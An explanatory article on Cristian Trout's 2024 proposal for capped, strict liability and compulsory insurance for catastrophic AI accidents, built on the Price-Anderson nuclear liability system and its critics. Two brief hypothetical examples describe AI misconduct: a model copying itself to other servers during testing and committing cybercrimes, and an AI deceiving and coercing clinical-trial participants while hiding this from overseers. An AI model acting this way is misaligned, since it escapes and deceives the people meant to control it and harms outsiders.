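# Cristian Trout's 2024 paper on nuclear liability and insurance as a model for AI

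## The paper and the nuclear liability system it draws on

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes a way to discourage catastrophic accidents caused by artificial intelligence and to compensate the public if they happen. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, would be solely liable for such accidents, whether or not they had been careless. The law would cap their liability and require them to insure against it. Trout bases the proposal on American nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act has combined capped liability with compulsory financial cover since 1957.

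The proposal relies on several legal and insurance concepts. Third-party liability is a duty to pay for harm to people outside the contract, such as the neighbours of a power plant. Under ordinary negligence law, those neighbours would have to prove that the defendant was careless. Strict liability removes that requirement, so they need to prove only the harm and its cause. Exclusive liability, also called channelling, makes one party solely liable, so that victims could sue the plant's operator but not the firm that made a faulty valve. A liability cap is a legal maximum on what the liable party must pay for one event. Insurance lets that party exchange an uncertain and possibly ruinous bill for a regular premium. It can also weaken the party's incentive to take care, because the insurer bears the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard.

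### Publication and argument

Trout wrote the paper as an independent researcher with support from the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, an AI safety organisation. The second Generative AI and Law workshop, held at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning in Vienna, accepted it as a poster. He posted it to the preprint server arXiv on 10 September 2024 and revised it on 8 July 2025.

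Trout later became a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), according to the *Cristian Trout* page of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. His earlier posts include a winter fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI and research with a student AI safety group at Harvard, and he has a master's degree in philosophy. AIUC has a commercial interest in AI insurance, which is more relevant to his later work than to the 2024 paper.

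The paper's four short parts move from liability to insurance and then to regulation. Trout would apply his liability rules to what he calls Critical AI Occurrences (CAIOs), events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. But liability alone may deter little, because a company can only lose what it owns. A firm that could never pay the damages it might owe is judgment-proof. Once an accident is large enough to bankrupt it, an accident ten times worse would cost it nothing more. Compulsory insurance would make the firm pay for some of that remote liability now, through premiums. Trout also expects insurance to ease a winner's curse, in which the developer that most underestimates a risk gets ahead of its competitors.

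Catastrophic AI risk is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, enormous events account for much of the expected loss, and insurers have no long record of such events to base prices on. Trout therefore expects them to estimate risk from how a system could fail, a method called causal risk-modelling. He also expects them to monitor their clients, advise on preventing losses and lobby for stricter rules. He hopes this would steer money into risk-modelling and safe design, and so make later regulation easier to write, but he does not offer it as a substitute for regulation.

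### Earlier work on AI liability

Legal scholars had been writing about AI liability for years before Trout, but he says they had largely ignored catastrophic losses. He makes an exception for Gabriel Weil, who proposed punitive damages against AI developers when modest harm could easily have been a disaster. Weil reasoned that a lawsuit after a true catastrophe comes too late, since the defendant could not pay and might no longer exist. Trout's answer to the same problem centres on compulsory insurance modelled on the nuclear system.

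The other work Trout builds on concerns smaller harms. David Vladeck, writing about driverless cars in 2014, argued for strict liability where nobody can trace an accident to a person's fault. Anat Lior has written on insurance as a way to regulate AI, and Miriam Buiten and co-authors have applied the economics of accident law to AI systems.

That economic tradition supplies the idea of the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. Suppose a thousand businesses use a model with the same dangerous flaw. The developer can repair the flaw once, while each customer would have to discover it and build its own protection, so the principle would make the developer pay for the harm. It could pick out a customer instead if the danger came from the way that customer had connected the model to its own machinery.

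### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but insurance was an immediate obstacle. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress that the contractor ICF prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a major accident seemed unlikely, but the claims from one could have exhausted all the available insurance and left the industry with large uninsured losses. Utilities and equipment suppliers indicated that they would probably stay out without some limit on liability. These firms stood to gain from a limit, so their word alone is weak evidence, but their position gets some support from the fact that insurers would provide at most $60 million in coverage.

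The 1957 Act filled the gap with public money. Reactor operators were liable for the first $60 million of damage to the public, and the federal government provided an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's loss, for the next $500 million. The Act capped total liability at $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 prices.

Over the next 25 years Congress moved the government's share of the liability onto the industry. From 1965, each dollar of private cover above the original $60 million reduced the federal indemnity by a dollar. In 1975 Congress went further and required the owners of large reactors to insure one another. If the damages from an accident exceeded the private cover, every owner would pay a "retrospective premium" after the accident of up to $5 million for each reactor it owned. When the NRC licensed the eightieth large reactor in November 1982, these commitments totaled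 $400 million. Together with the $160 million of private insurance then available, they reached the old limit of $560 million, and the federal indemnity for large reactors effectively ended.

Inflation made that easier, because the limit had stayed at the same dollar amount since 1957. By 1982 it was worth under $1.5 billion in 2019 prices, less than a third of its original value. Congress raised the shared payments steeply in 1988 and tied them to inflation. The table shows how the system changed, using figures from Arceneaux and colleagues and, for 2025, from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The last two rows include a 5% surcharge on the shared payments.

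| Year | Private insurance | Shared payments by reactor owners | Federal indemnity | Cap for one accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | None | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1982 | $160 million | $400 million | Effectively none | $560 million |
| 1988 | $200 million | $7.14 billion | None | $7.34 billion |
| 2020 | $450 million | $12.9 billion | None | $13.4 billion |
| 2025 | $500 million | $15.8 billion | None | $16.3 billion |

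These figures apply to reactors of at least 100 megawatts, meaning every commercial reactor in the country. The federal indemnity still covers smaller reactors and those at universities. In its 2021 report to Congress, the NRC recommended only modest changes to the Act, and in 2024 Congress extended the system to the end of 2065.

If an accident did $5 billion of damage to the public, the damaged site's insurance policy would pay the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors in the pool would cover the remaining $4.5 billion, paying about $47 million per reactor. A company with ten undamaged reactors would therefore owe about $470 million for another firm's accident. The law limits these payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so raising the full amount would take nearly two years.

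In a worse accident, each reactor's share could rise to about $158 million, which the owners would need more than six years to pay at the permitted annual rate. If a court found that claims might exceed that, the 5% surcharge would add about $7.9 million per reactor. The court would also have to approve a plan for dividing the money before payments went beyond 15% of the total. Above the cap, the Act commits Congress to consider further relief but doesn't specify a source for the funds.

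Most of the $16.3 billion is therefore money that reactor owners have promised to pay if there is an accident. Commercial insurers cover about 3% of the total. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium for their share at about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor, which works out at 22 cents for every $100 of cover. Owners pay very little for the shared layer until an accident happens. Arceneaux and colleagues give a flat charge of $30,000 per reactor for 2019. The shared layer shrinks each time a plant leaves the pool, which reduces the money available to victims.

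No claims have yet reached that layer. The most expensive American claims followed the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million in private cover at the time. Their response showed that the first layer can pay quickly (adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families), but it is little evidence of whether dozens of companies would pay billions of dollars for a competitor's disaster. Arceneaux and colleagues examined the owners' finances and concluded that the companies in their sample could afford between $20 million and $50 million per reactor in a year. The legal limit of $24.7 million is near the bottom of that range.

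The cap could also prove too low. Plant owners estimate in their risk studies that their most extreme projected accidents would have off-site economic costs of between $6 billion and $57 billion, and the upper figure is more than three times the current cap. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where three reactors released radiation, has passed $90 billion, according to media estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service. A similar American accident would have a higher limit of $47.8 billion, because each of the three reactors would trigger its own round of shared payments. Critics call the unpaid remainder a subsidy to nuclear power. Supporters reply that victims get an assured source of money, which ordinary lawsuits might provide more slowly or not at all.

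### Whether the operator alone is liable

American law requires a reactor operator's cover to protect anyone who might be liable for nuclear damages, whatever their connection with the plant. Insurers call this omnibus coverage. The Congressional Research Service writes that reactor owners "must assume all liability" for nuclear damages that courts award to the public, but suppliers and contractors can still be held liable. The law therefore achieves a similar result to the exclusive liability Trout wants for AI developers, without making the operator the only liable party.

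At Three Mile Island, for example, the financial protection covered the plant's owners, the companies that had designed, engineered and maintained it, and the vendors of its equipment. A resident with a claim did not have to work out which company was to blame, because the same fund covered them all. Arceneaux and colleagues call this "economic channeling". The Paris and Vienna conventions, the nuclear liability treaties of 1960 and 1963, go further and place the legal liability itself on the operator.

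The American version depends on the cap. Nuclear insurers told Arceneaux and colleagues that without a limit on total liability, every supplier would want its own policy. The market's capacity for nuclear risk is limited, so those policies would reduce the amount available to the operator. Insurers could also have to pay for one accident under several policies, and would offer less cover to protect themselves. For AI, the American precedent therefore supports concentrating the insurance on one party, but only indirectly supports making one party solely liable by law.

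### Extraordinary nuclear occurrences and CAIOs

An "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a category Congress created in 1966, triggers strict liability in the nuclear system. The NRC must find that a substantial amount of radioactive material or radiation was released beyond the site, and that it caused or will probably cause substantial damage to people or property there. Defendants then lose most of their usual legal defences. They can no longer argue that they took proper care, that the victim was partly at fault, or that a charity or public body is immune from suit. A claimant has to show only an injury or damaged property, its cost in money, and that the release caused it.

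Congress added the rule because many states at the time had no strict liability for nuclear accidents. Almost all have since adopted it, so the federal trigger matters less now. It remains relevant because, in lawsuits over lesser incidents, most federal courts still ask whether the operator exceeded federal radiation dose limits.

Trout's CAIO has a similar name to the extraordinary nuclear occurrence but covers more events. An extraordinary nuclear occurrence requires a substantial release and actual or probable damage, while a CAIO can also be an event that could easily have ended in catastrophe but did not. The NRC ruled that the Three Mile Island accident, the worst in the history of American nuclear power, was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence because the release was not substantial enough (*In the Matter of Whether the Accident at the Three Mile Island*). An AI accident that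 came as close to disaster might well count as a CAIO.

The two categories also have different legal effects. The nuclear cap, shared payments and omnibus coverage apply to nuclear incidents in general, and the extraordinary label only removes defences. In Trout's scheme, the finding of a CAIO would trigger strict liability, exclusive liability and the cap together, so far more money would depend on the definition. The NRC had considerable difficulty deciding whether Three Mile Island had caused "substantial damages" under the nuclear definition, and in 1985 it proposed new criteria. The NRC was judging harm that had already happened, whereas a court or agency assessing an AI near miss would have the harder task of judging how easily a catastrophe could have followed.

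## Who would be liable, for how much, and why insurance would be compulsory

### What would count as a CAIO

Trout suggests that the test for a CAIO might consider the money lost, how the system failed technically, the type of threat (for example, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm), and the people or objects affected (for example, critical infrastructure such as a power grid). He sets no monetary threshold, and he doesn't say whether an event must meet one criterion or several, or whether a court or an agency would decide.

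Those details could decide a case. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a regional power grid for an hour and causes $20 million of damage. A test based on critical infrastructure would make this a CAIO, but a $100 million threshold would exclude it. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) treats accidents above $100 million as large, though he uses that figure to classify accidents for analysis, not to draft a statute. He also writes there that his liability rules are meant for harm to outsiders rather than to the developer's customers. One of his examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

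Near misses are even less settled, because Trout includes them in his definition but never returns to them. Liability normally covers harm that has happened. If the grid failure did $20 million of damage but nearly spread across the country, the developer would owe $20 million. It would lose its usual defences, and the utility that deployed the agent would escape liability, but nobody would pay for the catastrophe that didn't occur. Charging the developer for that risk would require something like Weil's punitive damages, which Trout opposes.

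### Strict liability

Trout's main argument for strict liability is that developers are the least-cost avoiders. The economic studies he cites tend to support this, though they concern smaller harms. They also find that operators can do less to prevent harm as the model becomes more autonomous, or as the gap widens between what the developer and the operator know about it. Trout thinks developers are even more clearly the least-cost avoiders of catastrophes. That is plausible when the flaw lies in the model itself, but he gives little argument for it. In 2025 he again left the question for others to settle, while noting a growing consensus in his favour.

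He also appeals to fairness, using a theory of one-sided risk that Lior had applied to AI. The theory favours strict liability for a developer whose model brings down a power grid, because the households that depend on the grid pose no comparable danger to the developer. Two drivers on the same road, by contrast, endanger each other about equally.

Under Trout's version, the developer could not defend itself by arguing that it had taken proper care. It could blame the claimant only for wrongfully causing the harm or failing to limit the damage. A company that left infected machines running for a week after an AI-driven cyberattack might therefore receive less compensation.

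Weil also supports strict liability, partly because negligence is hard to prove. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a 2024 summary of his longer article, he explains that victims would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury, and that the law doesn't count "not building the system" as one. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he adds that negligence law only requires developers to follow established safety practices. It gives them little reason to invent better ones, which matters because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

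The rule could still leave potential victims worse off. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that strict liability could dramatically raise their cost of insuring against injury, and that they would lose overall unless the gain in safety exceeded this added cost. This probably matters more for a developer's customers, who would pay for its liability through higher prices, than for the strangers a CAIO might harm. Those strangers may have little insurance anyway. Trout's 2025 article describes the economy as largely uninsured against catastrophic AI risks, because existing policies almost always exclude events such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

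### Exclusive liability

Trout expects exclusive liability to reduce litigation. He also borrows the nuclear insurers' argument that they can offer more cover at a lower price if it is concentrated on one party.

Making one party exclusively liable gives everyone else less reason to be careful. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, distinguish harms caused by a system that isn't capable enough for its task, by a system whose goals conflict with its user's, and by misuse. Under existing law, developers and providers would generally be liable for the first two, although users might also be liable if they knew a system's limits and deployed it dangerously anyway. Users would be liable for misuse. Exclusive liability would release users from liability in all of these cases.

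This would change little for terrorists. As Weil and colleagues point out, a terrorist group is unlikely to have assets that a court could reach, so the threat of a lawsuit would not deter it. Criminal law would still apply. The loss of deterrence would be greater for wealthy, law-abiding deployers. A utility that gave an AI agent control of its grid without a manual override might have to compensate its neighbours for a minor blackout, but it would owe them nothing if the blackout was severe enough to count as a CAIO.

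Developers could respond by requiring safeguards in their contracts, but they would have to check whether thousands of customers complied. Trout doesn't say whether a developer could recover money from a careless customer. His later work doesn't model the problem either. His 2025 analysis concentrates on accidents that only the injurer can prevent, and he leaves accidents that depend on both sides' care to further research.

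### The cap and the $200 billion figure

Trout argues that a cap on liability need not encourage recklessness, because bankruptcy already imposes one. A developer with $50 billion in assets could pay no more than that for a $500 billion disaster, whatever a court ordered. If the law capped its liability at $200 billion and required it to insure that amount, victims could collect four times as much, and the developer would pay premiums for a risk it could otherwise ignore.

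This works only if the cap is well above what the developer could pay by itself. That would be true of most start-ups but is doubtful for the largest companies. Trout's 2025 article puts the net assets of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in the hundreds of billions of dollars each. For a company with $400 billion in assets, a $200 billion cap would halve the amount that victims could recover.

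Trout adds that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that AI's potential benefits justify keeping them affordable. Weil accepts that AI may bring wide benefits but would reward those benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. A liability cap is a poorly targeted subsidy because it is worth most to the developer most likely to cause losses above the cap.

Weil also rejects Price-Anderson as a model for AI. He was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had suggested it, and he doesn't mention Trout. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so society can rely on their rules to control the risk of losses above the cap. No comparable rules exist for the most capable AI systems, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. He thinks the nuclear bargain makes sense only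 if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims. Trout also wants liability to prevent accidents, so Weil's argument is a serious objection to the cap Trout proposes.

Trout would presumably reply with his claim that spending on safety against heavy-tailed risks is "likely inelastic", meaning that it would hardly rise if the potential liability grew. He suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. He offers the figure only as an example and gives no calculation or source for it. In his 2025 article he repeats the idea without a number, saying that safety efforts probably stop responding "beyond a certain damage level".

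The claim could be right if scientific knowledge limits safety more than money does, because greater liability would then add little protection. But Weil expects liability to push developers to look for new safety methods, and if he is right, their spending should depend on how much they could owe. Trout's later evidence doesn't favour $200 billion over any other figure. In 2025 he asked readers whether the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against an accident. His instinct was that they wouldn't. If so, larger sums stop making them more cautious well below $200 billion.

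Lower activity may not be a drawback, either. If a training run creates more expected harm than benefit, a liability rule should discourage it. Trout supports this point in his 2025 article, where he argues that the race for market share has plausibly already driven AI activity too high.

### Three reasons for a mandate

Trout's first argument is that developers are partly judgment-proof, so they would have little reason to buy enough cover voluntarily. In 2025 he cited Judson Boomhower's work on drilling companies as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve the behaviour of firms that would otherwise escape liability through bankruptcy.

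The same article substantially weakens this argument as it applies to the largest developers. Trout asked whether AI companies could pay an unexpected $20 billion, which he considers about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one firm. Using finances from around mid-2025, he concluded that the four technology giants almost certainly could, that OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising more money, and that smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. He wrote that the result surprised him and ran somewhat counter to his 2024 argument.

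A catastrophe could cause far more than $20 billion in damage. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025), and an AI system might help someone release a worse virus. Every developer would be judgment-proof at that scale, meaning unable to pay the damages in full, but an extra $20 billion of cover would barely change how much a company worth trillions stood to lose. The judgment-proof argument is therefore a good reason to make start-ups insure, but a much weaker reason to make the largest companies do so.

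Lawmakers could also require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. According to the economic theory that Trout cites, an asset requirement may work better when a firm mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance may work better when it mainly controls how bad the accident would be. AI developers can influence both, for example by testing a model before release and limiting what it can reach afterwards, so the theory does not clearly favor either approach.

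Trout's second argument is the winner's curse, which is hardest to correct when disasters are rare. Companies soon learn the true rate of frequent accidents, but they can misjudge the risk of a rare catastrophe for years without any sign that they are wrong. A premium would turn that risk into a regular expense, calculated by an insurer less enthusiastic about the product. Insurers also tend to charge extra for uncertain risks, perhaps because they have learned to avoid a winner's curse of their own. They can still fall prey to it, because when several insurers compete for a developer's business, the one that most underestimates the risk can offer the lowest price.

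The remaining argument for compulsory insurance is adverse selection. If insurance is voluntary, the riskiest developers may be the keenest buyers, which raises the price and drives safer developers away. A mandate requires safer developers to stay insured too. Trout's later article, however, describes evidence from other insurance markets that anxious people buy cover while overconfident people go without, which economists call advantageous selection. If developers behave the same way, adverse selection isn't the problem, and a mandate could make cautious firms subsidise reckless ones. Trout says it is unclear whether the pattern applies to companies. If it does, it strengthens his argument about the winner's curse, since the overconfident developers would be the ones that failed to insure.

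### What insurance would change: an illustrative example

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion loss. The law caps its liability at $200 billion, and an insurer covers that full $200 billion. These figures are invented. The "pure premium" is the expected claims alone, without the insurer's expenses or profit.

| Who bears the cost | Most they could lose in the accident | Expected yearly cost | Yearly cost if the risk halves | Saving from halving the risk |
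|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $500 billion | $500 million | $250 million | $250 million |
| Developer without insurance | $50 billion | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Developer's insurer (pure premium) | $200 billion | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |

A safety programme that halved the risk for $60 million a year would be a bargain for society, but an uninsured developer would lose money on it because it would save only $25 million. An insured developer could save $100 million in premiums and would go ahead. If the programme cost $150 million, society would still gain, but the insured developer would refuse. Under a $400 billion cap, it would save $200 million and accept. Trout's claim about caps above $200 billion therefore holds only if few worthwhile safety measures fall into this price range.

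All of this depends on the premium falling when the risk falls. Because the developer has insured its whole liability, it pays nothing beyond the premium if an accident happens. If the insurer charged a flat fee, the developer would save nothing by reducing the risk, and it would have less reason to take care than it would without insurance. A deductible, which makes the developer pay the first part of a loss, would restore some of the incentive.

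The premium would fall only if the insurer could see the safety work, judge its effect, and pass the saving on. Claims records would be almost useless for judging the effect, because accidents would be so rare. Over 50 years, the expected number of accidents among ten such developers would be 0.5 at the original risk and 0.25 at the lower one. It is also far from certain that the insurer would pass the saving on, because the law would oblige developers to buy cover and there may be only one seller. Trout therefore suggests regulating premiums or having developers form a mutual.

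Real premiums could also be so high that the reward for safety would be small by comparison. The pure premium in the example is 0.1% of the cover. After talking to insurers, Trout estimated in 2025 that they might charge 6% to 10% of the cover for a catastrophic AI policy of a few hundred million dollars. At 6%, cover of $200 billion would cost $12 billion a year, if any insurer would sell it, and a saving of $100 million would be less than 1% of that premium.

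### Losses that no insurer could cover

Some disasters, such as human extinction, would cause more harm than any insurance policy could cover. Weil designed his punitive damages for these risks. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces 100 people into taking part, hides this from its overseers, and causes each participant $100,000 of harm. Compensation totals $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. It therefore awards an additional $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million per participant.

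In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, a companion paper for the same workshop, Trout (2024) raises four objections to this use of punitive damages. It would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Accidents that reliably indicate an uninsurable risk may be hard to find. Courts would make erratic estimates from incomplete information. Finally, the signal to developers would be so confused that they might prefer to invest in lawyers instead of safety.

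Weil, whom Trout thanks for comments on both papers, doesn't appear to have published a direct reply, but his August 2024 essay addresses much of this. He concedes that current doctrine requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and that courts dislike punitive awards far larger than the compensation. The ratio in his own example is 200 to 1. He thinks legislation could solve the legal problem. He also answers that regulators have the same difficulty estimating risk, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed. This is a fair point against any scheme that relies on advance estimates, including Trout's. Weil admits that his approach works poorly if catastrophes are likely to happen without smaller accidents first.

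Trout would replace the lawsuits with a compulsory government indemnity. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a certain size, measured by computing power and adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the likelihood of those disasters in a regular survey. Some of the money would support safety research, and projects that attracted more private backers would receive larger public contributions. The indemnity could never pay out for human extinction, so for that risk the fee would act only as a tax.

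The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. The organisers reward answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If respondents predict that 10% of the group will call a disaster likely and 30% do so, that 30% earns a bonus. In theory, experts maximise their expected reward by answering honestly, provided they believe that enough of the others will too.

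Developers would still want to understate the risk, since a low estimate reduces their fees. Trout suggests increasing the rewards for honesty, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Under the second remedy, a developer might be tempted to exaggerate the danger to raise its competitors' costs. Trout would have independent experts make up the great majority of respondents, which should limit the effect of dishonest answers. But the method can only encourage experts to report what they believe, so it will reward them for a mistake if most of them share it.

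The pricing might also fail to reward precautions. Trout criticises the old federal indemnity for nuclear plants because its fees depended on a reactor's maximum power, so operators could not lower them by running a plant more safely. Yet in his own sample survey question, experts estimate how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. A fee based on their answers would encourage smaller training runs, but two developers using the same amount of computing power would pay the same, however different their precautions. Rewarding the safer one would require asking experts about each developer separately, and they would need to know a good deal about its internal practices.

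## Whether insurers would make AI developers safer

Trout's fourth and most disputed reason for compulsory insurance is that insurers would act as private regulators, an idea legal scholars call regulation by insurance. An insurer that has to pay for a catastrophe has good reason to find out how one could happen and to press its clients to prevent it. Trout thinks insurers might do this better than public institutions currently could. This works only if insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

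### Why insurers often do little about safety

Insurers have sometimes done a great deal to improve safety. In his 2025 article, Trout cites American car insurers that developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did and lobbied to make airbags compulsory. He also cites a study in which drivers who let an insurer monitor them for a possible discount became 30% safer. Insurance also appears to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but it sometimes made small, frequent pollution worse.

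Trout's 2024 paper answers two sceptics, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who wrote *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). He says the obstacles to insurers making their clients safer are mostly commercial. Inspecting clients and modelling their risks costs money. An insurer that pays for safety research also helps its rivals, whose clients can use the results for free. A client can take its insurer's advice and then buy a cheaper policy elsewhere, or leave because it finds the safety requirements annoying. An insurer may even face a lawsuit if its advice turns out to be bad.

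Liability insurers can also save money without preventing harm, by helping clients avoid blame. Trout's 2025 article mentions research on insurers that coached employers to avoid discrimination suits instead of improving the workplace, and on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who buried damning information. He argues that strict liability makes such tactics less useful. A developer's lawyers could still dispute what caused the accident or whether it counted as a CAIO.

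### Trout's exception for catastrophic risks

Trout claims that none of the commercial obstacles would apply to catastrophic AI risk. The potential losses are so large that insurers would almost certainly have to pool their money, which would leave no competitors to copy their work. Developers could not avoid strict requirements by going uninsured, because the law would make insurance mandatory. He predicts that insurers would take on five activities and gives a nuclear parallel for each.

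| Activity | Why Trout expects it | Nuclear parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Causal risk-modelling | Accidents are too rare for claims statistics | Insurers use causal models to assess plants and set premiums |
| Monitoring | The developer knows more about its risks than the insurer does | Specialist engineers regularly inspect plants |
| Safety research | A pool has no rivals that could benefit without paying | One pool has a monopoly on public liability cover |
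| Lobbying for stricter rules | A pool gains when the whole industry becomes safer | The same monopoly |
| Safety guidance | Clients cannot take the advice to another insurer | The pool shares inspection reports and recommendations |

The argument works best for guidance, because an insurer that covers every developer gains when they copy good advice from each other. For research and lobbying, the nuclear parallel shows only that the insurer has no competitors. Trout gives no example of the nuclear pool paying for research or asking for tougher regulation. The need for monitoring also doesn't make monitoring cheap. His 2024 paper doesn't explain how insurers would avoid being sued over their advice, but in 2025 he suggested that exclusive liability would protect them.

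An insurer whose customers cannot go elsewhere might also collect premiums while doing little for safety. This is one reason Trout favours a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. He writes that even sceptics of regulation by insurance accept that mutuals can be good at preventing losses.

### Inspections and peer pressure in the nuclear industry

The pool in Trout's examples is American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a joint underwriting association established in 1956. Relying on research by John Gudgel, Trout reports that ANI employs nuclear engineers and inspects the plants it covers. The inspections produce an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's basic premium. This factor correlates with the NRC's reports on plants and with a safety index the industry usually keeps private, so ANI seems able to tell safer plants from more dangerous ones.

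It is less clear that the surcharge has much influence on operators. In 1981 the annual liability premium for a one-reactor site ranged from $273,000 to $750,000, according to a study for the NRC by Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*. The variation appeared to come mainly from the size of the reactor and the number of people and amount of property nearby. An operator could not change any of these by running its plant more carefully.

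Trout's most impressive example is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island to police itself. INPO inspects plants, collects good practices and sends operators report cards. NEIL uses the inspections when it sets premiums, but INPO relies mostly on peer pressure. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1996), Joseph Rees described how INPO dealt with one utility that had ignored its warnings. It took the unusual step of sharing the warnings with the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

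This supports Trout's view that an industry can discipline its own members. It is weaker evidence about compulsory liability insurance, because NEIL covers the owners' own losses, such as damage to the plant and the cost of buying replacement electricity. Chernick and colleagues cite estimates of about $1 billion for decontaminating the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island, roughly 14 times what insurers paid for harm to the public. A nuclear operator therefore has a strong selfish reason to prevent a meltdown. An AI developer whose model disabled a power grid might lose customers and its reputation, but its own offices and computers could be unharmed.

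### What premiums implied about the risk of an accident

To show that insurers can price rare disasters, Trout compares two estimates of how often a reactor would have a serious accident. The Rasmussen Report, a government-commissioned 1975 study, put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). In 1981, Chernick and colleagues inferred from insurance premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years. Trout says a 1992 review of actual events showed that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

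Chernick and colleagues had a different purpose. They wanted to price a new insurance pool that would pay to dismantle reactors after accidents, so they worked backwards from what existing insurers charged. Their calculation for public liability cover used this formula:

P = R × F × (1 − N) ÷ (S × A)

P is the yearly probability of a major accident and R is the premium. N is the share of the premium spent on expenses, F is the share of losses that comes from major accidents, S is the insurer's average cost per major accident, and A adjusts for things like investment income and refunds.

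The average premium was $380,000. After subtracting 30% for expenses, the insurer had $266,000 left for claims, about 99% of it for major accidents. A major accident would cost the insurer between $73 million and $93 million on average. Dividing the amount available for major accidents by that cost gives a probability of between about 1 in 280 and 1 in 350 for such an accident, before the adjustment for A. After that adjustment and a similar calculation for property insurance, Chernick and colleagues estimated the probability at about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750.

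However, the insurers set these premiums in 1980, when they already knew about Three Mile Island. By early 1981 the larger American reactors of the standard type had operated for 416 reactor-years and had one such accident. Dividing one by 416 gives nearly the same answer as the insurers reached, so the match is weak evidence of foresight.

An older estimate is more favourable to insurers. In 1973, six years before Three Mile Island, Herbert Denenberg used the same general approach and estimated the risk at 1 in 1,700, about 12 times the risk in the Rasmussen Report. But he based his estimate on the price of the last million dollars of cover. Chernick and colleagues doubted that this price meant much, because operators had to buy the full amount anyway.

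The figures of 1 in 400 and 1 in 20,000 also describe different events. The Rasmussen Report counted core melts and predicted that most would do less than $1 million of damage to other people's property. The liability insurers were pricing accidents that would cost them at least $25 million, which could happen without a core melt if, for example, thousands of people had to evacuate. Chernick and colleagues gave this difference as one of four possible explanations for the gap. The other three were that the Rasmussen Report was biased, that the insurers used different information, and that the formula left something out.

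Trout concludes that insurers' estimate was more accurate than the official one, but the 1992 review doesn't settle whether he is right. In *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, Taylor (1992) examined "precursors", events at nuclear plants that could have led to core damage. He found that the risk had fallen substantially since the 1970s, but warned of "large uncertainties" in its absolute level. He never mentioned insurers or compared their estimate with the official one.

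Better support comes from an earlier study of precursors, which the NRC circulated in 1982. It estimated one case of severe core damage every 220 to 590 reactor-years. According to the NRC (1983), INPO reviewed the study and concluded that this rate was 30 times too high. Dividing it by 30 gives about one case every 7,000 to 18,000 reactor-years, much closer to the Rasmussen Report's estimate. However, INPO had an interest in a low number, and it also allowed for the expected benefits of repairs made after Three Mile Island.

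Later experience suggests that a yearly risk of 1 in 400 per reactor was at best a fair estimate for the 1970s. At that rate, today's 95 large reactors would have a serious accident about every four years, but the United States has not had a meltdown since 1979. Either the plants became much safer or the estimate was too high. The premiums show that nuclear insurers were cautious, but not that they could measure the risk of a catastrophe before one had occurred.

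### Whether insurance made nuclear power safer

ANI already insured Three Mile Island when the accident happened. Trout concedes that sceptics "have a point" about this, though nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without insurance. He takes the accident as a sign that mutuals work better than investor-owned insurers.

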